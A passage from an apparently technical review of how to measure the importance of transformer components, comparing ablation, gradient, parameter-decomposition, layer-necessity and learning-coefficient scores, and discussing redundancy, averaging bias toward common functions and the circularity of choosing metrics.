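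This works only because C is sometimes 0. If B is always near 3 and C near 2.9, redrawing C hardly ever changes the maximum, and even C's total index is close to zero. So if a component never fails on the chosen inputs, the total index can miss its backup, for the same reason that single ablation does.

### Swapping content and deleting it

*Beyond Importance* adapts the total index to transformers. A standard way to estimate the index is to redraw one component, leave the others alone and calculate

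T_i = average of (Y − Y after redrawing X_i)² / (2 · variance of Y)

The study redraws a component's output at the last token by swapping in the output from a similar prompt. It then applies the same formula to zeroing and subtracts:

contrast = swap index − zero index

A positive contrast means that the wrong content does more damage than no content. The study interprets this as a sign that the component carries information about the task. It takes a negative contrast to mean that later computation needs some output from the component, whatever its content.

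GPT-2's first MLP block had a clearly positive contrast on factual prompts, with a swap index 2.3 times its zero index. When the model was completing "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing the block's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from 1st to 95th place. The block ranked first of 24 on the study's index, but 9th by ordinary zero ablation, 11th by projection onto the answer and 13th by an improved form of attribution patching.

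Part of that difference in rank probably comes from the averaging. The index squares each change, while a score that averages signed changes lets gains on some prompts cancel losses on others. Deletion itself doesn't necessarily make the block look unimportant, since the block also ranked first in the study's comparison of zero, mean and swapped replacements.

The contrast has a simpler interpretation when a component's contribution just adds to the metric. Suppose one component adds 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the rest. A random swap changes the metric by 6 half the time, so the average squared change is 18, compared with 9 for zeroing. If another component adds 2 or 4 equally often, the average squared change is 2 for swapping and 10 for zeroing. The contrast is positive if the variance of the contribution exceeds the square of its mean. A positive contrast may therefore mean only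 that a component's output varies a lot relative to its mean, not that the wrong output disrupts later layers in some special way. The ratio of the swapping effect to the zeroing effect can reach 2 for an additive component, not far below the first MLP block's 2.3.

Better-controlled swaps indicate what kind of content the block carries. When the two prompts concerned different subjects and different relations, such as ownership and location, the block's swap index was 0.214. Keeping the relation the same lowered the index to 0.081, while keeping the subject the same lowered it only to 0.172, so the block seems to carry mostly information about the relation. The attention module in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, as its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same. These results are more informative than a single importance score, but the study changed only one group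 of components at a time, so it can't measure how they substitute for each other.

### Removing whole communities of heads

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* finds candidate sets for joint ablation from the model's weights, without running any text. For a component that writes to the residual stream through a matrix W and a later one that reads from it through R, it calculates

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

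where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high if the later component reads the directions that the earlier one writes to. The study links pairs of heads with unusually high values and divides the resulting network into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained the model's five top induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

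The study tested this community on prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The drop in loss from the first copy to the second measures how much the model gains from copying. The table shows the percentage of this gain that mean ablation removed, with the median of five draws for each random control.

| Model | Top five induction heads | Whole community (number of heads) | Random heads from the same layers | Random heads outside the community |
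|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 94.7 (30) | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 93.4 (47) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 108.5 (184) | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 101.3 (32) | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0 | 86.2 (25) | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 97.1 (443) | 90.5 | 2.9 |

(Values above 100 mean that the model predicted the repeat worse than the first copy.)

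Removing the top five heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the gain, while removing whole communities destroyed between 86 and 108 per cent. GPT-2 medium and large copy almost normally without their top five heads, although Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads don't self-repair.

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from splitting up the community in GPT-2 small, since larger sets would be expected to do more damage even without redundancy. Removing one head that attends to the previous token destroyed 1.9 per cent of the gain, and removing the 24 other heads that aren't among the top five destroyed 13.5 per cent. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9 per cent, nearly five times the sum, so these heads must be able to compensate for the loss of one another.

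The relation between those 25 heads and the top five is different. Their separate effects, 72.9 and 60.8 per cent, add up to much more than the 94.7 per cent for the whole community. We would expect this if the two groups carried out different steps of one process, since breaking either step would stop it. This fits the usual account of induction, in which a head that attends to the previous token supplies information to the induction heads.

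The controls are convincing for only some of the models. In GPT-2 small and medium, removing random sets of heads had almost no effect. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1 per cent of the gain, so the result is not evidence that the community in particular matters, and the study treats this model as a caveat. The community in GPT-2 large contains a quarter of all heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, which suggests that the removal badly damaged the model in general.

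In Pythia-2.8B the community is so large that 222 of the 443 heads in the same-layer control came from the community itself, so that control can't test whether the community is special. The other control is stronger, though it didn't match the layers. Removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community destroyed only 2.9 per cent of the gain.

Five draws are also very few. For the 24 heads in GPT-2 small, the median control destroyed 5.6 per cent, but one of the five destroyed 36.1 per cent, more than the 24 heads themselves. Random heads are also an easy comparison, and the controls don't show whether ablating the 30 highest-ranked heads on an ordinary importance score would have done as much damage as ablating the 30 in the community. The study ablated only the community whose function was already known, so it didn't test whether the other communities correspond to anything the model does.

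### Causal importance in parameter decomposition

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) define importance in terms of removing components together. They split a model's weight matrices into many pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. They then train a second network to predict each piece's causal importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece is unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same when the piece is fully or partly removed, in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

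This rule is stricter than requiring that the model still work when all the unimportant pieces are removed. If one piece adds 2 to the output and another adds −2, removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does, so the rule counts both as important.

For the toy network, the rule would allow importances of 0 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 0.2 for D. D gets 0.2 because a fifth of its value still reaches the cap of 1. B and C can't both be 0, since removing them together changes the output by 3. But if B has an importance of 1, removing C never changes the output. So the rule guarantees that the important components are enough to produce the output, but it can give a backup an importance of 0.

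Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues use masks. A mask multiplies each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and one with importance 0 can be scaled anywhere from fully removed to fully present. During training, they draw some masks at random and choose others adversarially, adjusting the numbers to change the model's output as much as possible. The training penalises both changes in the output and high importance values, so it favours having as few important pieces as possible.

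In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method assigned nonzero importance to an average of 205 pieces at each token, out of about 10,000 that were ever in use. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, with only the important pieces kept. So removing most combinations of unimportant pieces raises the loss only slightly.

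The worst combinations damage the model's output. After 20 steps of adversarial adjustment, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160, when the model's predictions had little relation to the original ones. The learned importances therefore don't satisfy the any-combination rule in its strict form.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness to adversarial masks is desirable. An adversary can add up thousands of tiny effects that would never line up by chance, and counting every piece involved as important would leave almost nothing unimportant. But without complete robustness, a low score means only that removing a piece is safe in typical combinations. The 20-step and 160-step results show how much that conclusion depends on how hard the adversary searches for an exception.

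## How far the measures agree

Two importance scores can disagree because they are noisy or because they measure different things. Repeating the measurements helps to tell which. If each score contains independent random error, a standard result in statistics says that

observed correlation ≈ true correlation · √(r₁ · r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each score with a repeat of itself. If two scores measure the same quantity and each has a repeat correlation of 0.8, they should correlate with each other at about 0.8. For noise alone to lower that to 0.27, each score would have to correlate with its own repeat at only about 0.27. Noise also can't turn a positive correlation into a consistently negative one.

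### Gradients and ablation in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, compared gradients with ablation in four-layer transformers that reverse or sort lists of numbers, training ten copies for each task. Each model has 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks, for a total of 20 components. The gradient score is the average norm of the loss gradient on a head's value matrix or an MLP block's second matrix. The ablation score is the drop in accuracy under mean ablation, where a list counts as correct only if every number is right. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on longer lists, at a length where each model still got 20 to 75 per cent right.

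Ye calls a component a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places higher by ablation than by gradient, and a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places lower. Judged by ablation, the gradient undervalues the heroes and overvalues the bloats. A later version of the paper, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports similar correlations but very different results from removing these components.

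| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation, reversing | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Mean rank correlation, sorting | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Lowest correlation in one copy, sorting | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy lost without two undervalued components, sorting | 32.0 points (one copy) | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy lost without two overvalued components, sorting | −3.5 points (one copy) | 25.4 points |

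The difference between the tasks is too large to be chance, since the standard errors of the two means in the earlier version are about 0.04 and 0.08. The negative correlations are much weaker evidence. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 20 components vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a correlation of −0.18 in a single copy doesn't show that the gradient ranks components backwards.

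The earlier version concluded that the undervalued components were essential and that the overvalued ones were often noise. But its figures for sorting come from a single copy, the one with the negative correlation. The later figures suggest the opposite, because removing the overvalued components did nearly twice as much harm as removing the undervalued ones. Ablating one component at a time had ranked the overvalued components low, so in this case the gradient's higher ranking seems to have been more accurate.

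Redundancy would explain this, and the later version reports that removing overvalued components together did 14 times as much damage as removing one of them did on average. The heads probably do back each other up, but that ratio overstates the interaction. If removing any one of three components lowers accuracy by 1 point and they don't interact, removing all three lowers it by 3 points, which is already three times the average. The paper doesn't state how many components were removed together. If it was about 3.5, the average number of overvalued heads per copy, the joint damage would be about four times the sum of the single effects. If it was only two, the joint damage would be seven times the sum. The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the average single effect, which must have been at most about 7 points because accuracy can't fall by more than 100.

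The measures can also disagree because a norm is never negative, while removing a component can raise accuracy. In the ablation ranking, a component that raises accuracy by 3.5 points when removed comes below one that does nothing, although only the first affects the output. Such increases are more likely with these test lists because the models get many of them wrong, and some components may contribute to the errors.

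### Weight gradients depend on an arbitrary scale

Part of the gap between gradient norms and ablation effects may come from how the weights are scaled rather than from what the components do. A head multiplies its input by a value matrix and later by an output matrix. Doubling the value matrix and halving the output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged but halves the gradient on the value matrix. Suppose the value matrices of two heads have gradient norms of 2 and 3. Rescaling the second head this way lowers its norm to 1.5, which reverses the ranking by gradient norm but leaves every ablation effect the same.

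Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling of this kind can produce any ranking of heads by the norm of their weight gradients, because it can raise the heads' scores one at a time, without limit. In 66 tests on text classifiers, Kim rescaled the attention heads' query and key matrices without changing any prediction, and typically only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. In an extreme case, a pruning method removed 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, but four of the 22 differed between versions. One pruned version was 94.84 per cent accurate and the other 50.92 per cent, close to guessing.

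These rescalings were deliberate, and rankings in trained models may be affected less, because the eight public models in the study were already close to balanced, needing scale factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. But rankings changed even under the mildest rescaling Kim tried. Multiplying the gradient by the weight or by the activation cancels the effect of rescaling. The three-norm product that Guo and Sheridan use for pruning is only partly protected from it, because the query and key norms change in opposite directions but nothing offsets a change in the value norm. Repeating Ye's comparison with gradient times activation would show how much of the gap comes from scale.

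### Necessity and plasticity

A study of whole layers found a disagreement that noise can't explain. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared two meanings of importance:

necessity of a layer = loss with the layer bypassed − normal loss

plasticity of a layer = norm of the change in its weights during fine-tuning

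Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task. The researchers mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix. They ranked each model's layers both ways on ten tasks and averaged the rank correlations. The models included transformers and state-space models such as Mamba, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

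| Model | Correlation | Without the first layer | With full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | +0.05 | not run |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | +0.10 | not run |
| Mamba-790m | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 |

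In all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, a layer's necessity (the damage done by bypassing it) correlated negatively with how much fine-tuning changed it. Early layers are the most necessary, while fine-tuning changes late layers the most. The first layer accounts for 62 per cent of the total necessity on average, but the correlations stay negative without it. They also stay negative when fine-tuning changes all the weights, so LoRA isn't the cause.

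The values vary more across models than their signs suggest. Qwen3-14B and the two largest transformers are close to zero. The four models in the main Mamba series range from 0.22 to 0.28, but Falcon-Mamba-7B is at −0.02. In another test, Abbes and colleagues restricted both measures to the same half of each layer. The values for Llama-3.1-8B were −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for MLP blocks, while those for Qwen3-8B were −0.07 and +0.15. Necessity and plasticity are therefore strongly opposed in the smaller Llama models and weakly opposed in several of the Qwen models.

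In Llama-3.1-8B, plasticity is negatively correlated with necessity. Noise is not a plausible explanation, because the plasticity measure is quite consistent: rankings from attention and MLP updates correlate at 0.84. Even a single measure can produce different rankings. In Qwen3-8B, the necessity ranking from ablating only the attention modules is essentially unrelated to the one from ablating only the MLP blocks (a correlation of −0.03), so which layers count as necessary depends on which part of the layer is removed.

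Plasticity predicted how much transformers forgot during fine-tuning, but did not do so consistently in state-space models. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task and then on another, changing the same few layers both times, and measured how much perplexity on the first task rose. In the transformers, it rose on average to 3.24 times its earlier value when they trained the most plastic layers and 2.33 times when they trained the least plastic. The rise was larger for the most plastic layers in all five transformers. In the state-space models, the averages were 2.11 and 2.00, and the direction of the difference varied between models.

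But a highly plastic layer, one that fine-tuning changes a lot, isn't necessarily a good one to train, because the changes may not be useful. In tests on smaller Llama and Qwen models, training the most plastic layers beat training the least plastic in only 23 per cent of task comparisons for Llama and 29 per cent for Qwen.

### Which side gradients and activations take

Abbes and colleagues also correlated other scores with necessity and plasticity. The table gives averages for transformers.

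| Score | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient on the layer's weights | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Norm of the layer's activations | −0.35 | +0.84 |

They group gradients with necessity and activation norm with plasticity. They suggest that scores computed on the original model tend to reflect necessity, while those that use fine-tuning reflect plasticity. Activation norm doesn't fit this pattern, because the paper describes it as requiring no training.

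A simpler explanation for the correlation of 0.84 between activation norm and update size is that both rise with depth. Any two scores that rise from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly, whatever they measure. If activation norms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive layers and update sizes are 1, 3, 7 and 20, the rank correlation is exactly 1, even if neither influences the other. A more demanding test would be to subtract the average trend with depth and check whether layers with unusually large activations for their position also change unusually much. Without that test, the correlation is weak grounds for using activation norm to predict which layers will change most.

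Another size-related score agrees only loosely with ablation. It measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared this score with the drop in performance after removing each layer, in three models on ten tasks, and found some correlation. But layer 16 of an OLMo model had a very low score and a substantial effect on performance. The paper also proves that a layer's score can be almost zero even when removing the layer takes accuracy from perfect to zero, because later layers can depend on a small change.

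### Why the two studies can both be right about gradients

Ye warns that gradients fail to identify what matters, while Abbes and colleagues find that gradients align with necessity. The numbers are compatible, since Abbes and colleagues' correlation of 0.47 lies between Ye's results for sorting and reversing. The studies also measured different things.

The most important difference is probably the size of the component. Ye removed single heads, and other heads in the same layer may be able to do a removed head's work. Bypassing a whole layer removes those substitutes too. In the toy network, B has the largest gradient and D the largest removal effect, but B and C treated as one component rank first on both measures. In Ye's sorting models, the overvalued components were mostly heads in the first two layers, and removing two of them together was very damaging. Scoring whole layers might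 therefore have made the gradient and ablation results agree more closely.

Both studies used weight gradients, but Ye took the norm for one matrix per component, while Abbes and colleagues took it for the whole layer. Ye measured damage by accuracy on complete lists, and Abbes and colleagues measured it by loss. Ye's models have under a million parameters, learned a single algorithm, and were tested on lists longer than those in training. The language models Abbes and colleagues used have at least 600 million parameters and were trained on ordinary text.

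The damage also occurs in different layers. In the sorting models, the heads that ablation ranks far above their gradients are mostly in the last two layers, whereas in the language models, bypassing early layers does the most harm. A gradient score that favours early layers would therefore agree with ablation in the language models and disagree in the sorting models, even if the gradient behaved the same way in both.

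### Whether one correct score could exist

Abbes and colleagues cite a theorem that would seem to settle the matter. They write that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proved that no attribution method can satisfy three reasonable conditions together. That paper shows the opposite. The conditions apply to methods that divide credit for an output among the network's inputs, relative to a baseline input:

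- Sensitivity: if changing one input from its baseline value changes the output, that input gets some credit.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function give the same credits.
- Completeness: the credits add up to the total change in the output.

Integrated gradients satisfies all three conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the stronger result that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies these conditions and a few others.

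No impossibility theorem forces importance scores to disagree, but the three conditions don't guarantee a unique answer either. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), where the inputs rise from a baseline of 0 to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients raise both inputs in proportion, so x₁ is always the smaller one and gets all the credit. The Shapley value gives each input half. Both methods satisfy the three conditions, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

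Implementation invariance is also too strict for internal components, because two networks can compute the same function with entirely different parts. It seems fair to require only that a head's score stay the same when its weights are rescaled without changing its output. Ablation and gradient times activation for the head's output both meet this requirement, but the weight-gradient norms in both studies don't.

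### Reading a disagreement

A disagreement between two scores can suggest what to test next, even if the component's function is unknown.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High weight gradient, low ablation effect | Other components can take over; the activation is small; the weights have an unusual scale | Ablate it together with likely substitutes; compute gradient times activation |
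| Low gradient, high ablation effect | The model's response is flat near the normal activation but changes further away | Average the gradient along the path to the replacement value |
| Large activation, low ablation effect | Later components don't read the output; under mean ablation, the output may simply be constant | Compare zero ablation with mean ablation |
| High necessity, low plasticity | The model relies on the layer, but fine-tuning changes other layers more | Check whether the layer stands out from its neighbours in depth |

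For example, one of Ye's early heads might have a high gradient and almost no effect when removed. If gradient times activation is also high, a small activation or an unusual weight scale probably doesn't explain the mismatch, and the next step is to remove the head along with others in its layer. If removing them together has a large effect, the head is a poor choice for pruning once the others are gone. If that effect is small too, the model may be sensitive to small changes in the head but not to its full removal, or removing the head may help on some inputs and hurt on others, so that the effects cancel in the average. Measuring the effect on each input separately would test the second explanation.

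## The circularity of choosing components before their function is known

Every follow-up test for a disagreement between scores requires the researcher to choose a metric and a set of inputs, and it is hard to choose well for a component whose function nobody knows. One could therefore argue that ranking such components is circular:

1. Every importance score depends on a metric and an input distribution.
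2. A researcher can justify choosing them only by some idea of what the components might do.
3. That idea is what the ranking was supposed to help find.

On this argument, a ranking can't come before knowledge of function.

The opening premise is nearly right. Activation size can be measured without an output metric, and the communities in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* come from the weights alone. But showing that one of those communities mattered still required text and a known behaviour.

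The conclusion goes too far, because having "some idea" of a function is much less than knowing it. The researchers who traced the names task in GPT-2 began with the guess that some heads handle names. They ended up distinguishing name movers, backup heads and heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, none of which were in the original guess. The argument is more convincing as a charge of bias, because the choice of metric and inputs limits which functions a ranking can reveal.

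### Whether ordinary loss is neutral

A researcher can measure a component's importance by its effect on the model's loss over a large, general sample of text. Training reduces this loss, so the researcher can justify the metric without first having a theory of what any particular component does. But because the loss is an average, it favours functions that the model uses often.

Suppose that ablating one component raises the loss by 5 nats on one input in a million and has no effect on the rest. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. An extra 5 nats means that the right token gets about 1/148 of its former probability.) Ablating another component raises the loss by 0.001 nats on every input, which changes the right token's probability by a tenth of a per cent. The average effects are

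rare component: 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats

everyday component: 0.001 nats

The rare component scores 200 times lower, although the model can't handle a certain kind of input without it. The two components would have equal scores only if one in 5,000 inputs were of that kind.

A larger sample doesn't fix this, because 0.000005 is the component's correct average. A smaller sample usually makes it worse. With 100,000 inputs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rare input never appears and the component scores exactly zero. If the rare input appears once, the component scores 0.00005, which is still only a twentieth of the everyday component's score.

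Ranking components by their effect on average loss suits an engineer who wants to prune the model while increasing that loss as little as possible. It is a bad way to find which component responds to an unusual and dangerous request. The ranking doesn't depend on which researcher's theory is right, but it gives more weight to common functions than to rare ones.

### Scores that look for rare effects

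A researcher could replace the average with a score that gives more weight to large effects, such as the maximum effect on any input. A tail score averages only the largest effects, such as the top 1 per cent. A conditional score averages the effects on one kind of input, such as computer code. The table gives the results for a million inputs, including the single rare input.

| Score | Rare component | Everyday component |
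|---|---|---|
| Mean over all inputs | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| Maximum | 5 | 0.001 |
| Mean of the top 1% of effects | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Mean of the top 0.1% of effects | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Mean over a subset of 1,000 inputs that includes the rare one | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The maximum separates the two components most clearly, but noise easily inflates it. Suppose a third component has no particular function, and its ablation effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Its largest effect in a million inputs will be about 4.9 nats, nearly the same as the rare component's. In a sample of 1,000 inputs it would be about 3.2 nats, so maxima from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

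Tail scores are less sensitive to single outliers, but the researcher must choose how much of the tail to average. In this example, the rare component ranks higher only if the tail is smaller than 0.5 per cent of inputs. Choosing the cutoff therefore involves guessing how rare the function is.

The inputs on which ablating a component raises the loss most can be more useful than the component's importance score. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and no MLP blocks. They ablated each of two induction heads and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. One head's tokens involved more punctuation and special characters than the other's. They used the same method to find other heads that help to match brackets. Such a list also helps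 to separate a real function from noise, because the inputs should have something in common if the function is real.

Conditional scores bring back the original problem, because a researcher who chooses code as the subset must already suspect, at least vaguely, that code matters. The researcher can also score every component on dozens of subsets, but more high scores will then arise by chance.

All three remedies fail if the rare input isn't in the sample. A researcher needs about 3 million inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. Ablating each of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B on every input would take about 3 billion runs. Estimating the effects with gradients would reduce this to about 3 million backward passes, but the estimates are least reliable when an ablation has a large effect, which is the case that matters here.

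### Scores that need no chosen behaviour

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a behaviour at all. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues proposed the refined local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a component's weights. Hold all the other weights fixed, and let V(t) be the volume of settings near the component's trained weights that change the loss by less than t. The coefficient is

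λ = −log₂ [ V(t/2) / V(t) ], in the limit as t approaches 0

Suppose a component has one weight, and moving it by w raises the loss by w². The loss rises by less than t when w is between −√t and √t, so the length of this range, V(t), is 2√t. Halving t multiplies V(t) by 0.71, which is (1/2)^0.5, so λ is 0.5. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, λ is 0.25, and if the weight has no effect, λ is 0.

The coefficient measures complexity more than importance. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, tended to score low, while heads that had memorised many short phrases scored high. Yet the final order of these 16 heads was very close to their order by resample ablation, which takes less computation, so the coefficient added little to the ranking.

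The heads' coefficients were more informative when the researchers tracked them through training. Heads of the same type had curves of similar shape, and the researchers say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final scores alone. So the method depends on saved copies of the model from throughout its training, which outsiders have for only some models.

Computing the coefficient still requires choosing a loss, a set of inputs and a way to divide the model into heads. The choice of inputs changed the results. The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one scored much higher on code. The theory also assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss, which is hard to check. The researchers trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

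In theory, the coefficient avoids the rare-input problem, because it ignores the size of an effect. Suppose that moving a weight by w raises the average loss by 0.000005·w² in a rare component and 0.001·w² in an everyday one. Halving t multiplies V(t) by 0.71 in both cases, so both have λ = 0.5. But nobody can take the limit in a real model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient as

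λ ≈ nβ · (average loss after small random changes to the weights − normal loss)

where nβ is a constant that they set to 30, and the random changes favour low loss and stay near the trained weights. With their settings, the formula gives about 0.00000075 for the rare component and 0.00015 for the everyday one. The estimates differ by a factor of 200, just as the average ablation effects did.

Susceptibilities are a related family of scores. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced them to measure how a component responds when the training data shifts slightly, for instance towards code or legal text. For a single token in its context, the susceptibility of a head is

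χ = −covariance of (φ, loss on this token − average loss)

over small random changes to the weights, where φ measures a quantity tied to that head. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) explains the sign: a negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the loss overall also tend to make this token less likely.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text, using a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Each token gets a list of numbers, one per head. Grouping tokens with similar lists produced 510 clusters, including words that begin sentences, variable names in mathematics and the opening brackets of multiple-choice options. Half of the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had learned from a larger Pythia model. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up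 to 1.4 billion parameters.

Nobody specified these categories before the analysis, so the method is a better answer to the circularity argument than a single average. A researcher can find a cluster first and then look for the heads that respond to it. But the method still relies on loss, the 13 text sources and heads as the units. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens would appear, on average, less than once in 780,000 tokens, so it could not form a cluster.

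### Screening as a loop

Researchers can also accept these biases and defend the ranking as a first step. They screen components with a rough metric, study the highest-scoring ones, use the results to choose a better metric, and rank again. The starting guess can be wrong, because later rounds may correct it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe a similar process in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. Studying behaviour narrows down the possible mechanisms, studying mechanisms narrows down the possible functions, and any inconsistency between the two is a reason to investigate further.

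Neuroscientists have used such a loop for decades with functional localisers, short brain scans that find a region by what it responds to. As EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?* explains, a researcher might compare responses to faces and objects, mark the region that responds more to faces, and then study that region with a separate task. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended the practice in *Divide and conquer*, noting that such regions are easy to find in each person but vary in location. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) recounts how work on the face region led to the discovery of many other specialised regions.

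The method has critics. Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, replied that only the practice of brain imaging would resolve the debate. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, warned that the method assumes a localiser picks out essentially the same tissue that the main task activates, and that variation within one person can violate this assumption and bias the results.

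Researchers also use a localiser to find the region involved in a known function, such as seeing faces, whereas they rank unknown components before looking for their functions. A localiser most closely resembles a conditional score, because it finds only what someone thought to contrast.

The discovery of food-selective regions illustrates this limit. According to MIT, researchers found most of the regions for faces, places, bodies and words by looking for them. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, instead analysed responses to thousands of photographs without specifying any categories. They recovered the four known kinds of selectivity and found an unexpected one for food, more than 20 years after Kanwisher discovered the face region.

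*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* disputes that interpretation, arguing that the regions respond to food as a kind of graspable object. It also notes that some early studies found food responses using ordinary contrasts, and that three data-driven studies reported no selectivity for tools, although their photographs included some. The support from other groups is also less independent than it looks. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, found food-selective regions too, but Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, note that all three reports relied on the same dataset. An open-ended search can therefore find something that localisers overlooked without settling what it does, and it can also miss things.

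### Misses that a selection hides

Khosla and colleagues could look for new kinds of selectivity because a brain scan records many regions that nobody has marked as interesting. A researcher who saves activations only for selected components has no data on the others to search.

Suppose a model has 1,000 components. A researcher selects 50, studies them and finds that 40 have a role in the behaviour of interest, a success rate of 80 per cent. If 60 of the other 950 components also have such a role, the researcher has found only 40 out of 100, but has no data that would show this.

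Ranking the components again helps only if the new ranking covers all 1,000. If the new scores come from the saved activations of the first 50, no other component can enter the selection. Even a complete ranking may miss important components outside the first 50 if the new metric comes from studying those 50. Someone who starts with prompts about names will find heads that handle names, write better prompts about names and find more heads of the same kind. The rankings will become stable, which may look like confirmation. The loop is harmless only if evidence from outside the selection can change the next round.

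Studying a random sample of the unselected components gives a rough but useful estimate of how many components with a role the selection missed. If the researcher examines 50 of the 950 unselected components and finds that 3 have a role, the best estimate is that the selection missed 57, with a 95 per cent interval from about a dozen to about 150. Finding none in a sample of 50 would still be compatible with up to about 55 misses, and lowering that limit to 10 would take a sample of about 250 that also contained none.

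The researcher should study the sample with inputs and metrics other than those used for the ranking. Kramár and colleagues check low-scoring components with the same metric they used to rank them, so their check can detect bad estimates but not a metric that is too narrow. The selected components also need testing on new inputs, because the data used to select them will tend to overstate their importance.

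A random sample of components doesn't make up for missing inputs, either. The rare component from the earlier example might be in the sample and still appear to do nothing. Someone would notice its effect only by recording it until the rare input appeared, which is one reason to log a few randomly chosen components over time.

### What a high rank on one task reveals

The circularity argument assumes that a metric chosen with a function in mind will rank components with that function highest. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani found that this often doesn't happen. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions.

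They scored components on 1,000 prompts per task with two variants of attribution patching. One uses integrated gradients. The other, relevance patching, changes the backward pass, for example by treating attention weights as constants. For each prompt they kept the top 10 per cent of components. A task's circuit consists of the components that made the top 10 per cent on at least half of its prompts. They then calculated

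reuse = average share of a prompt's top components that belong to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

If accuracy on a task falls by 60 points when its own circuit is removed and by an average of 55 points when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is 5 points. Accuracy was measured on 200 separate prompts, and the analysis was repeated with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and MLP blocks.

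| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
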